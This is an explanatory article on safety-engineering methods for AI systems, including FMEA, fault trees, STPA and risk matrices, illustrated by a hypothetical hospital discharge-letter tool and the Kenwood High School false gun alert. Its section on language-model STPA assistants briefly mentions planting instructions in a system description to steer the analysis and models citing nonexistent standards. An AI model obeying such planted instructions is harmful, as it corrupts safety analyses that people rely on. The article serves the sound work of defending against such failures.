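| More | The doctor corrects a signed letter, and the practice receives both versions | The clerk updates the prescriptions from the first one |
| Other than | The letter goes to the patient's previous family doctor | The current one prescribes a tablet that is dangerous with the new medicine |
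| Late | The patient goes home on Friday and the letter arrives on Monday | The patient takes the stopped tablets all weekend |

A missing letter may be worse than a flawed one. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries* (2024) cites research that associated a missing summary with a 79% higher rate of readmission within seven days. This doesn't prove that the missing summaries caused the readmissions, since wards may be most likely to skip them on their worst days, but it is a reason to list "no letter", which a team concentrating on the model's mistakes might overlook. The "other than" and "late" rows are also easy to miss, because the letter in each can be accurate.

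Researchers have suggested extra guide words for machine learning, such as "incomplete" and "perturbed". *Planning for Mistakes* recommends applying guide words to training data and monitoring as well as to outputs. A team that applies the 11 common guide words to 20 elements has 220 combinations to consider.

A bigger weakness of HAZOP is that it takes the design intent for granted. The algorithm that ranked American patients for extra care was intended to predict their costs. Guide words would have led a team to consider predicted costs that were too high, too low or missing, but probably not to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict.

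### Fault trees

A fault tree shows what would have to happen for an unwanted event to occur. The team puts that event at the top and breaks it down into the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The events that the team doesn't break down further are called basic events.

Kästner illustrates this with a driverless train that traps a passenger in a door. For this to happen, the camera system must miss the passenger and the pressure sensor must fail, or an operator must override both. Kästner advises treating a model's mistake as a basic event, because engineers can rarely say exactly why the model made it.

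For the hospital, the top event could be "the patient takes a stopped medicine", in this case the blood thinner. Two things have to coincide:

- The patient has the tablets. Either some are still at home, or the signed letter omitted the change and the practice renewed the prescription without querying it.
- The patient doesn't know to stop. Nobody on the ward explained the change, and the letter either omitted it or put it in words the patient didn't understand.

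The signed letter omits the change only if the draft omitted it and the doctor didn't notice. The draft omits it if the model left it out or the medicine list was out of date.

The next step is to find the minimal cut sets, which IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* defines as the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. A set with only one event is a single point of failure. This tree has five minimal cut sets. Four of them contain four events each: the draft omits the change (for either of two reasons), the doctor misses the omission, the ward doesn't explain the change, and the patient has tablets (from either of two sources). The fifth contains only three: the patient has tablets at home, the instruction is unclear, and the ward doesn't explain the change. In that case the tool has reported the change correctly and the practice has done nothing wrong.

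The missing explanation on the ward looks like the best thing to fix because it appears in all five sets, but that depends on how the team drew the tree. Suppose a nurse tells the patient to stop the tablets, and a week later the practice issues a new prescription. The patient could reasonably assume that the family doctor had restarted them. A team that thought of this would add a route that an explanation on the ward doesn't block.

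AND gates can also make harm look less likely than it is. Suppose the doctor misses one omission in ten and the ward fails to explain the change to one patient in ten (invented figures). If the two failures are independent, they coincide for one patient in a hundred. If both happen on the same understaffed shifts, they could coincide for as many as one in ten. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) covers how to include it in a tree.

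Fault trees show combinations of failures, which FMEA tends to miss, but only for an event that someone has already thought of. The team can therefore use FMEA and guide words to look for new problems, then draw fault trees for the few worst ones.

### From the table to the design

The hospital can't prevent every mistake by the model, but it can change what has to happen before a mistake hurts someone. Most safeguards add an event to a cut set, though occasionally a redesign removes a cut set entirely. In Kästner's train example, the door could close on a passenger if the software that reads the pressure sensor crashes, so the door should stay open by default whenever that software stops responding.

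Designers have to decide how much the software should do by itself. *Planning for Mistakes* takes three options from Geoff Hulten, who wrote a book on building such systems: the software can act automatically, prompt a person to decide, or simply show information. Automation makes sense when mistakes are rare, minor or easy to repair. Prompts are better when a mistake would be serious, but people start dismissing them if they appear too often. The discharge tool could fill in the date of admission automatically. It could prompt the doctor only when the draft and the pharmacy record disagree about a high-risk medicine. For each diagnosis, it could show the source sentence from the notes, which would make "exclude epilepsy" easy to spot.

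Reversible actions limit the damage from mistakes that get through. The hospital can send a corrected letter, but it can't undo the effects of tablets the patient has already taken for a week. The practice's update of the prescription is the last point at which the error can be reversed, so the practice could require the family doctor to confirm any renewal of a blood thinner after a hospital stay.

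Guardrails check an output before anyone acts on it, often using fixed rules instead of a model. One example is the check that blocks the signature when the draft and the pharmacy record differ. The check has to read the live record, because the nightly copy of the medicine list could be as out of date as the draft.

A second language model is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. *Automating the quality monitoring of a hospital discharge summary improvement project* (2026) found that language models reproduced clinicians' ratings of summaries well overall, but less well for the section on medication changes. That section is where the hospital most needs a dependable check. The paper suggests that the clinicians may have rated it less consistently, so the lower agreement may not be entirely due to model errors.

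The tool also needs a fallback for when a source it relies on is unavailable. For example, if it can't reach the pharmacy record, it could leave the medicine section blank for the doctor to fill in. This takes the doctor more time, but it is safer than showing a list that looks complete but is a day old.

Rechecking the fault tree shows which risks these changes leave uncovered. The live check adds an event to the four cut sets that include an omission, but it does not help the patient who has tablets at home and an unclear letter. The standard sentence "Stop taking these tablets, including any you have at home" would help that patient. New safeguards can also cause problems, so DeRosier and colleagues have teams test each change for new weaknesses. Here, a blocked signature on a Friday evening could cause the late letter listed in the HAZOP table.

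### FMEA for building the model

The tables so far treat the model as a finished part. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) applies FMEA to the process of building a model. Five of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, and the sixth works for TÜV Rheinland, a testing and certification company.

They divide development into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the deployed model, and provide a completed table of failure modes, causes and good practice for each. For instance, if data collection takes too long, the model may learn from the wrong season. If the test data aren't independent, good results may mean little, so the developer should collect a separate set. If developers can't restore an earlier version, they will find it hard to deal with a bad update.

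A hospital that buys a tool can't carry out most of these steps, but it could ask the supplier for the completed table. If the supplier couldn't say where its test letters came from, that would also be useful for the hospital to know.

The ML FMEA is a company's proposal, and Schmitt and colleagues say they have yet to demonstrate it on an applied example. Some of their remedies also fit the failures poorly. For a badly chosen algorithm, they recommend tuning the settings, which would leave the wrong algorithm in place. The ML FMEA is best used as a checklist for developers. It won't show what a clerk does with the letter, and Schmitt and colleagues don't present it as a complete safety method.

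### The objection that model errors aren't random

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA and fault trees are unsuitable for AI systems because engineers developed them for hardware, whose parts fail at random. Steel axles, for example, break largely independently of one another, so engineers can measure their failure rate and use it to calculate how reliable the whole train is.

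Software fails whenever an input triggers a design flaw, not because it wears out. Every copy fails on the same input, and the only fix is to change the design. Khlaaf calls such failures systematic and argues that treating them as random won't uncover the design problems behind them.

Models are worse in this respect because their designers decide how they learn but not what they learn. Kästner describes an obstacle detector that is right 99.99% of the time but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), this happens because learning methods keep the overall error rate low partly by accepting more errors on rare cases. The error rate rises when those cases become more common, as often happens when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is used at a hospital that treats mostly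 veterans or rural patients.

In an invented example, the discharge tool omits a medicine change from 50 of 10,000 letters, and all 50 concern the 60 patients who changed wards during their stay. The omission rate is 83% for those patients and zero for everyone else, so the overall rate of 0.5% doesn't describe the risk to either group.

Khlaaf also objects that analysing parts one by one misses problems that arise from the system as a whole. On this view, FMEA is a tool for finding component defects and should be used within a broader analysis of the system.

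Kästner agrees that model errors aren't random but still recommends these techniques. The techniques give no guarantees, but they make a team think through failures in an orderly way, which is better than unstructured brainstorming or no analysis. The two positions are compatible. Khlaaf's argument is a good reason not to write 0.5% next to a row and multiply it through a fault tree. But the row is still worth having, because an omitted blood thinner can make a patient bleed whether the omission was random or systematic, and the five cut sets don't depend on probabilities. The hospital should still count omissions, as long as it counts them separately for different groups of patients and starts again when the supplier changes the model.

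Khlaaf's point about the whole system is harder to answer, and a longer table won't address it. There is also little practical experience with these methods to settle the argument. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) says that developers of machine-learning products rarely use FMEA or STPA, and that both take a lot of work and depend heavily on experts.

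### A defined operating domain

Khlaaf's alternative starts by defining the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Developers of self-driving cars call this the operational design domain. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so a claim that it is safe means little unless it states the conditions. Khlaaf wants the same for AI systems in general, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. Aviation authorities likewise approve each aircraft design separately.

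Khlaaf describes the domain under five headings: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which a hazard could arise, protected characteristics such as race or disability, and assets such as data and staff. Assessors consider the headings in combination and record the hazards they find. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier's training data under-represent some groups, so it is more likely to miss a cancer when used on a patient who isn't white.

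The discharge tool's domain might be adults who stayed on one of two medical wards, with typed notes and a working link to the pharmacy record. The tool would decline to write a draft for any other case. Within the domain, combining "disability" with "interface" might lead the team to consider a blind patient whose screen reader reads the medicine table column by column, so that each dose is no longer read out right after the medicine's name.

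This answers part of the objection, because a team that has to consider wheelchair users or ward transfers is less likely to hide them in an average. But ten options under each of four headings already make 10,000 combinations for a single application, so assessors still have to choose. Khlaaf illustrates the method with three hazards and doesn't test whether it finds more than FMEA. A hospital could use both, using the domain to set the scope of the FMEA table.

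The system must also detect when it is being used outside its domain. The National Academies point out that a detector that relies on machine learning will make mistakes too. Ordinary code can check a patient's age or ward, but only from what is in the record. If nobody recorded that a patient had changed wards, the tool would treat the case as routine and draft the letter.

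## Find unsafe decisions around the model, even when no part fails

Suppose a discharge letter tells a patient, in plain words, to stop the blood thinner until a blood test shows that the kidneys have recovered. The draft is correct, the doctor reads and signs it, and the patient does as it says. The hospital assumes the family doctor will order the test, and the family doctor assumes the hospital will. Nobody orders it, the patient never restarts the tablets, and two months later a clot causes a stroke. (The case is invented.)

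An FMEA table would probably miss this stroke, because everyone did their own step correctly. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), described in Leveson and Thomas's 2018 handbook, is based on the idea that safety depends on control. People, organisations and software all make decisions, and a decision that is harmless in one situation can be dangerous in another, especially when the decision-maker lacks information. Engineers have used STPA in space programmes, nuclear power and aviation. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts it to AI.

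Analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. They diagram who controls what, look for decisions that would be unsafe, and work out why someone might make them. They then turn these explanations into safety requirements.

### A cancelled gun alert at Kenwood High School

Armed police responded to a false gun alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, even though people had spotted the mistake within about two minutes. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was eating Doritos outside the school after football practice. The county's schools use Omnilert software to search security-camera images for guns, and it flagged the object in Allen's hand. An Omnilert spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner that the company's monitoring staff thought the image closely resembled a gun and forwarded it.

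The official timeline of what followed comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
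| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The principal made the report 11 minutes after the cancellation and 13 minutes after the alert. An early article in The Baltimore Banner said the cancellation came after the search, but according to the official timeline, it came 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

Officers pointed guns at the students, handcuffed Allen, searched him and found no weapon. When they looked at the alert picture together afterwards, several concluded that the object looked more like a bag, according to WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*. The number of students they searched is in dispute. The Banner, describing the body-camera footage, reports that officers detained the whole group and searched one person. Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board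 and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that officers handcuffed and searched all of them, their lawyers say on the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page. No court has ruled on the claims.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education published its findings in November 2025, and the Baltimore Banner describes them in detail. Fifteen people received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal reported trying to reach the safety staff and noticing the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds. Investigators heard that principals had been trained in person, but they couldn't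 confirm it because nobody provided attendance records.

Omnilert and the school superintendent both said the system had worked as intended, although the software and Omnilert's staff had both mistaken a bag of chips for a gun and the principal had bypassed the safety office. But the district employed reviewers to catch such false alarms, and they caught this one, though their decision had no effect on the police.

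### Losses, hazards and controllers

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon define a loss as a violation of something a stakeholder values, so the term covers more than injury. At Kenwood, the losses to avoid would include a student or officer being killed or injured, an unjustified search, and students no longer feeling safe at school. Allen's grandfather told the Banner that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where the police had found him.

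Two hazards could lead to these losses. One is a needless armed response, in which police approach unarmed students because they believe one of them has a gun. The other is an unnoticed gun, meaning one brought to school that nobody who could respond knows about. An analysis that listed only the needless response could recommend switching off the alerts, which could leave guns unnoticed.

Analysts describe hazards within a system boundary, which encloses what designers and organisations can influence. In Rismani, Dobbe and Moon's example, a construction company can put a fence around the roof it is repairing but not around the neighbour's. Similarly, a school district can influence whether armed officers come, but it can't control whether a frightened student runs from them. According to the students' complaint, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag*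 (2026), one officer thanked them for not running away, adding that running "would have been a real problem".

Analysts next draw a diagram of the controllers, which are the people, organisations or software that can direct something else. An arrow down from each controller shows its control actions, and an arrow back up shows the feedback it receives. Analysts also note how each controller makes decisions and what it believes about the situation (STPA calls these beliefs its process model). The table gives this information for Kenwood, reconstructed from the public accounts.

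| Controller | Control actions | What it had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software | Flag an object | Camera images |
| Omnilert's monitoring staff | Forward the alert | The flagged image |
| District safety staff | Notify the police; cancel the alert | The image, a short video and the camera's location |
| Principal | Phone the school resource officer | The image and video, but not the cancellation, which the principal hadn't noticed |
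| School resource officer | Call the precinct | The principal's report |
| Precinct | Send officers | The school resource officer's call |
| Officers at the school | Detain people; search them | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and what they could see |

Under the district's written procedure, alerts reach the police only through the safety staff, and principals receive them "for awareness purposes". A diagram copied from the procedure would therefore leave out the route that led to the search. The table also shows that the police department had the information it needed. One of its representatives had helped to cancel the alert, but the precinct still sent officers.

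### Four ways an action can be unsafe

For each control action, analysts then ask when it would be unsafe for the controller to skip it, take it in the wrong circumstances, take it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table shows this analysis for two of the actions at Kenwood.

| Way of being unsafe | Cancelling an alert | Sending officers |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Reviewers leave a false alert active | The precinct sends nobody when a student has a gun |
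| Given wrongly | Reviewers cancel an alert about a real gun | The precinct sends officers after reviewers have cancelled the alert |
| Too early or too late | Reviewers cancel after officers have already confronted the students | Officers arrive after a shooting has begun |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Doesn't apply, because cancelling takes only a moment | Officers keep students in handcuffs after finding no weapon |

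A description of an unsafe control action should specify the controller, the action, how it is unsafe, the circumstances and the hazard. For example, "the precinct sends officers to a school when reviewers have cancelled the alert, which leads to a needless armed response" includes all five. "Poor communication between school and police" doesn't specify any of them precisely enough for anyone to fix the problem.

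The last row of the table matters most for actions that continue over time. In the hospital example, pausing the blood thinner is safe for a few days but dangerous for two months. A team that asked what would happen if the pause lasted too long would need to know who ends it, and would find that neither the hospital nor the family practice thinks that is its job. The team might then require the letter to name the person who will order the blood test, give a date, and tell the patient whom to phone if nobody has called by then.

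### From scenarios to requirements

To understand why someone might take an unsafe action, analysts write scenarios in which a reasonable person could take it. They look for missing or late feedback, false beliefs and poor decision rules. Several scenarios could explain why police responded to a cancelled alert, and each suggests a different requirement.

| Scenario | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
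| The cancellation arrives as a separate text while the principal is studying an enlarged image | The word "cancelled" appears across the image and video as soon as reviewers cancel the alert |
| The principal can't reach the safety staff and assumes that nobody has dealt with the alert | The alert shows who is reviewing it, and someone always answers that person's phone |
| The principal believes that reporting alerts to the school resource officer is part of the job | Only safety staff may call the police because of an alert, though anyone who sees a gun in person should still call at once |
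| The precinct treats the call as a new report | A dispatcher checks whether the alert is still active before sending officers |

Even the district was unsure about the rule for principals. Its spokesperson first told the Banner that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school resource officer, then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with the central safety staff. If the district could get the rule wrong in the days after the incident, a principal looking at what seemed to be a gun could also get it wrong.

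The Lawyers' Committee, which represents the students, proposes a requirement similar to the last one in the table. It wants dispatch systems to log cancellations automatically, dispatchers to check an alert's status, and responding officers to know when a call began with an AI alert. Although the Committee has a side in the case, its proposals are sensible because they would work even if a principal missed the message. The inspector general also found that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. A safeguard that only changed what happened inside the school would stop working at that point.

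New requirements need the same four checks as the original actions. If a student has a gun, a dispatcher who spends five minutes checking an alert makes things worse. The rule could be to send officers if the safety staff don't answer within 30 seconds (an invented limit), and to radio the officers if a cancellation comes through while they are on their way.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of by text message, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025. School resource officers also received reminders about after-hours procedures. Using the app might prevent another overlooked message, and training might prevent another call like the principal's. But people forget training,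 and none of these changes would make a precinct check an alert before sending officers. According to the students' complaint, the system is still in use at Kenwood. The students want a court to bar the county from using it until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

Charles County, another Maryland district, was already sending alerts only to its security team, not to principals. Its safety director told the Banner that principals aren't security experts, and that the team usually sends them a picture and asks who the student is. This lets the team use the principal's knowledge without giving the principal an alert to act on. The arrangement may be harder to run in Baltimore County, which has far more students.

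### Why fewer false alarms would not have been enough

*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. If both figures cover the same alerts, 1,000 flagged objects would produce 40 alerts for the district, and fewer than one of those would require notifying the police.

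The students' complaint describes more than 99% of the alerts as false positives. Matthews points out that some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that did warrant a closer look, so the figures don't support that description. Still, the district's reviewers have to cancel almost every alert they see, so the system depends heavily on cancellations working.

A better detector would give reviewers fewer alerts to cancel. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers cancel 4,000 alerts in two years and someone still reports one in every 1,000 of those to the police, causing four needless armed responses. Halving the number of alerts would reduce the armed responses to two, which is worth doing, but each would be as dangerous as before. The number might not fall that far, because principals who rarely receive an alert may take each one more seriously and have less practice in handling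 it.

Even a detector that never made a mistake would not remove the hazard. If an off-duty police officer wearing a gun collected their child from school, the software would correctly flag the gun and the reviewers would correctly cancel the alert. But a principal who missed the cancellation could still send armed police to confront the parent.

Designers can also reduce false alarms by making the software flag an object only when it is more certain, but it will then miss more guns. In a separate lawsuit against Omnilert, a student injured in the fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 alleges that the software failed to detect the gunman's weapon. The court hasn't established this either. The two cases are a reason to keep both false alarms and missed guns on the list of hazards, since reducing one can increase the other.

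### The advantage of hindsight

This analysis is much easier in hindsight, because anyone who has read the timeline knows to look at the principal's phone call. A team working in 2023, before the district switched the system on, would have had to consider 36 combinations from the nine control actions in the table above, many with several possible scenarios. It might have spent most of its time on the detector, and it might have left out the principal's call because the procedure gave principals no role in contacting the police.

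The team would have had a fair chance of finding the problem if it had asked a few principals what they would do if, at seven in the evening, they received a picture of a student with a gun. Some would probably have said they would call the police, but this is all a guess. A proper test would give a similar system to analysts who hadn't heard of Kenwood and check whether they listed a police response to a cancelled alert before one happened.

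### How STPA differs from FMEA in practice

FMEA would also have been reasonable to use for Kenwood, though it leads people to notice different things. A team using it would have listed the ways each step could fail, including the software mistaking a harmless object for a gun and perhaps a principal overlooking a message.

| | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A part or step that can fail | A loss, and the decisions that could lead to it |
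| Typical question at Kenwood | What if the software takes a bag for a gun? | What if the precinct sends officers after a cancellation? |
| Result | Failure modes, often ranked by a score | Unsafe control actions and safety requirements |
| Likelihood | Usually rated | Not rated |
| Tends to miss | Harm that occurs although each part does its job | How a particular component fails, and how often |

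The evidence on using FMEA or STPA for social and ethical harms comes largely from one group of researchers. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assess or manage the ethical risks of machine learning at six companies. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. They described their current practice and gave their first impressions of the two methods. The study concluded that both methods could give structure to work that is often disjointed, but would be hard for companies to fit into a fast-moving industry.

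The participants were reacting to a description of the methods and may never have used them. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts, and all the participants already worked on ethical risks, so they were probably more receptive than most product teams would be. Martelaro and colleagues' earlier study of eight practitioners was less encouraging. It concluded that existing hazard analysis tools couldn't readily support machine learning, and that teams lacked incentives and underestimated the effort needed.

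The group then tried both methods on software that generates images from text. For *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held workshops with 15 professional artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models to gather information. They analysed three parts of the process: preparing the training data, combining the image model with other models in a product, and artists' use of the result. The lead author carried out one FMEA and one STPA on each part, six analyses in all, and three co-authors commented on drafts.

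Without detailed knowledge of the model, the researchers found social and ethical problems as well as functional ones. These problems arose between models in the same product, between the product and its users, and between development teams. Neither method was designed to find social harms, and the researchers hadn't altered either one to do so. These results support using safety engineering beyond aircraft and power stations.

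The case is weaker evidence about which method is better. FMEA produced failure modes with priority scores, while STPA produced unsafe control actions with requirements, so counting the entries on each list wouldn't show which method is better. The same person did both analyses of each part and could have carried ideas from one to the other. The researchers present the case as an illustration, not a full analysis. For now, the best reason to use both methods is that analysts can use them to answer different questions.

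In the 2024 study, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA alone to three systems: a linear regression model to warn of sepsis in premature babies in the Netherlands, a reinforcement learning system, and an image generator. STPA's main steps worked for all three with a few adaptations. The researchers turned the adapted steps into a guideline called PHASE, for people with no training in system safety, and revised its wording after four people tried an early draft.

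The researchers say the approach can reveal hazards that build up from several minor problems, makes social causes explicit, connects each harm to someone who can prevent it, and supports monitoring for new hazards. Kenwood illustrates the value of connecting a harm to someone who can prevent it, because the requirement for dispatchers belongs to the police and no change by Omnilert could meet it. But the researchers were judging their own analyses, and they didn't test whether the hazards they predicted later occurred.

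### Cost, judgement and open-ended systems

STPA takes time. In the image-generation study, the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, or 60 to 72 hours for all six, after the workshops and interviews. A full analysis of a large system would take longer. But Baltimore County is spending $2.6 million over three years on the gun detector, so even a month of an analyst's time would be a small part of the cost. A team can also start with the few actions that could do the most damage, such as sending armed officers.

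The results also depend on which part of the system the analysts choose to examine, and Rismani, Shelby and colleagues warn that the differences can be drastic. An analyst who stopped at the edge of the school system would have treated "notify the police" as the end of the process. Having two teams draw the diagram separately would reveal some of these choices, and showing it to a principal and a dispatcher would probably reveal more. Neither step would make the method objective, but others can at least see from the diagram what the analysts left out, and object.

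A harder objection is that STPA comes from engineering, where people agree on what counts as an accident, such as a plane crash. People disagree about many of the harms attributed to AI. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon respond by treating every potential harm as valid. This keeps analysts from dismissing a harm early because it is unfamiliar, but it doesn't help a school district decide how many needless searches it would accept to find one gun, which remains a political decision.

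Social systems are also difficult to draw as controllers and feedback. Analysts usually put the people with the most authority at the top. At Kenwood, this would put students at the bottom, with almost no control and no way to give feedback except by complaining. The list of losses partly makes up for this because it includes unjustified searches of students, even though students control so little.

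Allen is Black, and his grandfather asked whether the software was more likely to flag Black students, and whether the principal would have contacted the police about white ones. The inspector general found no bias, and according to the Banner, the software looks at moving objects and doesn't consider race or gender. Leaving out race doesn't rule out bias by itself, since the algorithm that passed over sick Black patients didn't use race as an input either. Analysts could use STPA to record both of the grandfather's questions as scenarios, one about the software and one about the principal's decision, but it can't answer the first. For that, someone would have to compare how often the software wrongly flags students of different races.

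### Language models as assistants

Much of the work in STPA is going through combinations, so several research groups have given parts of it to language models. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, say that the method's cost limits its use more than doubts about its value do. In their tool, a model drafts the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and way the action could be unsafe, and the model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply. This prevents the model from skipping a combination, but it can still fill a slot with something useless.

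Tetteh and colleagues point out that researchers had used such tools to analyse many kinds of systems but had not analysed the tools themselves. A model may cite a safety standard that doesn't exist, or write a requirement too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". If the tool keeps no record of prompts and model versions, nobody can later find out where a requirement came from. Someone could also plant instructions in the system description to steer the analysis, or email a report before its errors are resolved.

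Running STPA on the tool revealed some of these problems and led to 29 rules. Of these, 21 govern what the model writes. The other eight govern the software around it, which must, for example, log every call and block the export of a report that fails its checks unless an engineer gives a written reason. On 20 test prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, adding the 21 writing rules raised the average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85. A general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference.

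The tool's results also depended on the quality of the model. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of Claude models that included Opus 4.8 recovered 18 of the 21 writing rules and all eight of the others, while a weaker pair recovered 12 of the writing rules and three of the others. But the software that checked for the rules looked for particular wording, and it agreed only modestly with a language-model judge (a kappa of 0.39). The researchers also report that an early result that seemed to show full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings, which is a good reason to run such a tool more than once.

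In these runs, models from five vendors listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, so a list's length is weak evidence of its completeness. An early version of the tool compared two analyses and reported total disagreement because they used different names for the same controllers. Matching entries by meaning found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement than matching them by shared words.

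A model given only Baltimore County's written procedure could fill every slot and still miss the principal's call to the school resource officer. People should therefore draw the control diagram themselves, after talking to those who do the work, and use the model to go through the combinations. They can then go over its suggestions with a principal, a dispatcher and a police officer.

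## Rate how severe and how likely each harm is

By now the hospital has dozens of scenarios and can't fix them all at once. It rates each one to decide which to fix first and whether any should stop the tool from going live. The rating covers both how bad the harm would be and how often it will happen. Most problems with these ratings arise when teams merge the two into one score.

### Severity: how bad, how lasting and how many people

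The clinical safety report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, an English standard for sharing health records, grades harm by how serious the injury is, whether the patient will recover soon, and whether it affects one patient or several.

| Severity | One patient | Several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery; inconvenience | |
| Significant | Minor injury with slow recovery; significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery; inconvenience |
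| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery; severe psychological trauma | Minor injury with slow recovery; significant psychological trauma |
| Major | Death; permanent incapacity; severe injury with slow recovery | Severe injury with quick recovery; severe psychological trauma |
| Catastrophic | | Death; permanent incapacity; severe injury with slow recovery |

On this scale, a bleed that keeps a patient in hospital for a week is considerable, while a stroke that leaves the patient disabled is major. The scale doesn't distinguish two deaths from two hundred, since both are catastrophic. It also covers loss of privacy only through the distress or injury it causes, so the hospital should add a line for it. Such a loss can be permanent, because a violent partner who learns something from a letter can't be made to forget it.

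Raters also need to make the same assumptions about what happens after an error. *A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies’ Speech-to-Text Function* graded transcription errors on four levels, from low harm to death, assuming that nobody corrected the error and someone acted on it. This is a good convention because the doctor's checking affects how often harm happens, and including it in the severity score would count it twice. Omitting a blood thinner from the transcript might kill one patient and do nothing to another, so the team should rate those as two scenarios instead of averaging them.

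### Likelihood and the risk matrix

A risk matrix is a table that gives a risk rating for each combination of severity and likelihood. In the NHS version, ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable. A 3 is undesirable, and acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further would outweigh the benefit, and a 1 needs no action.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
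|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The likelihood levels are described in words, from "negligible or nearly negligible" to "certain or almost certain", with no period or number of cases specified. The same tool can therefore get different ratings. Suppose an omission permanently disables one patient in every 10,000 letters (an invented figure). For a single letter, the likelihood is very low and the rating is 2. Over a month, the hospital should expect about one case, so the likelihood is high and the rating is 4. Over a year, a case is almost certain and the rating is 5. The hospital can avoid this inconsistency by writing likelihood as a frequency, such as "1 in 10,000 letters, or about one a month".

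The matrix can also rank harms in a strange order. Inconvenience that is almost certain to affect several patients gets a 4, so the hospital must reduce it. A death that is merely "possible" gets a 3, which the hospital may accept if it can't practically do more. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 problems with such tables, including this kind of inversion and range compression, where very different risks land in the same cell. Krisper would replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. That goes too far for a new tool with little data, but assessors should use a matrix to sort scenarios for discussion, not to decide which death is acceptable.

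### The risk priority number

Many FMEA teams add a third score for how hard the failure is to detect. They rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft omits a medicine change | 8 | 4 | 6 | 192 |
| Draft contains a spelling error | 2 | 10 | 10 | 200 |

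Spelling errors are very common and nobody checks for them, so they score 10 both for how often they occur and for how likely they are to go undetected. A team that addressed the highest-scoring problems first would start with spelling.

Multiplying the scores is unsound because they are ordinal, meaning they show only order. An 8 for severity is worse than a 2, but nobody has shown that it is four times worse. The team could just as well have labelled the ten severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. The order of the levels would be the same, but the omission would score 128 × 4 × 6 = 3,072, while the spelling error would still score 200. The team can't learn anything about patients from a ranking that depends on the choice of labels. The ranking is also sensitive to small differences in scoring. If one rater had given the omission a 7 for detection instead of a 6, it would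 have scored 224 and come first.

Adjusting the scores until the list looks right would only hide the problem. In 2019, the American and German car industries' joint FMEA handbook replaced the number with an "action priority" table, which puts severity first and assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of scores. The hospital could make its own table without multiplying scores.

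| Worst plausible harm | Reaches patients every month | Reaches patients less often |
|---|---|---|
| Death or lasting disability | Stop using the tool | Fix before more wards use it |
| Injury with recovery | Fix before more wards use it | Fix at the next update |
| Inconvenience | Fix at the next update | Record it |

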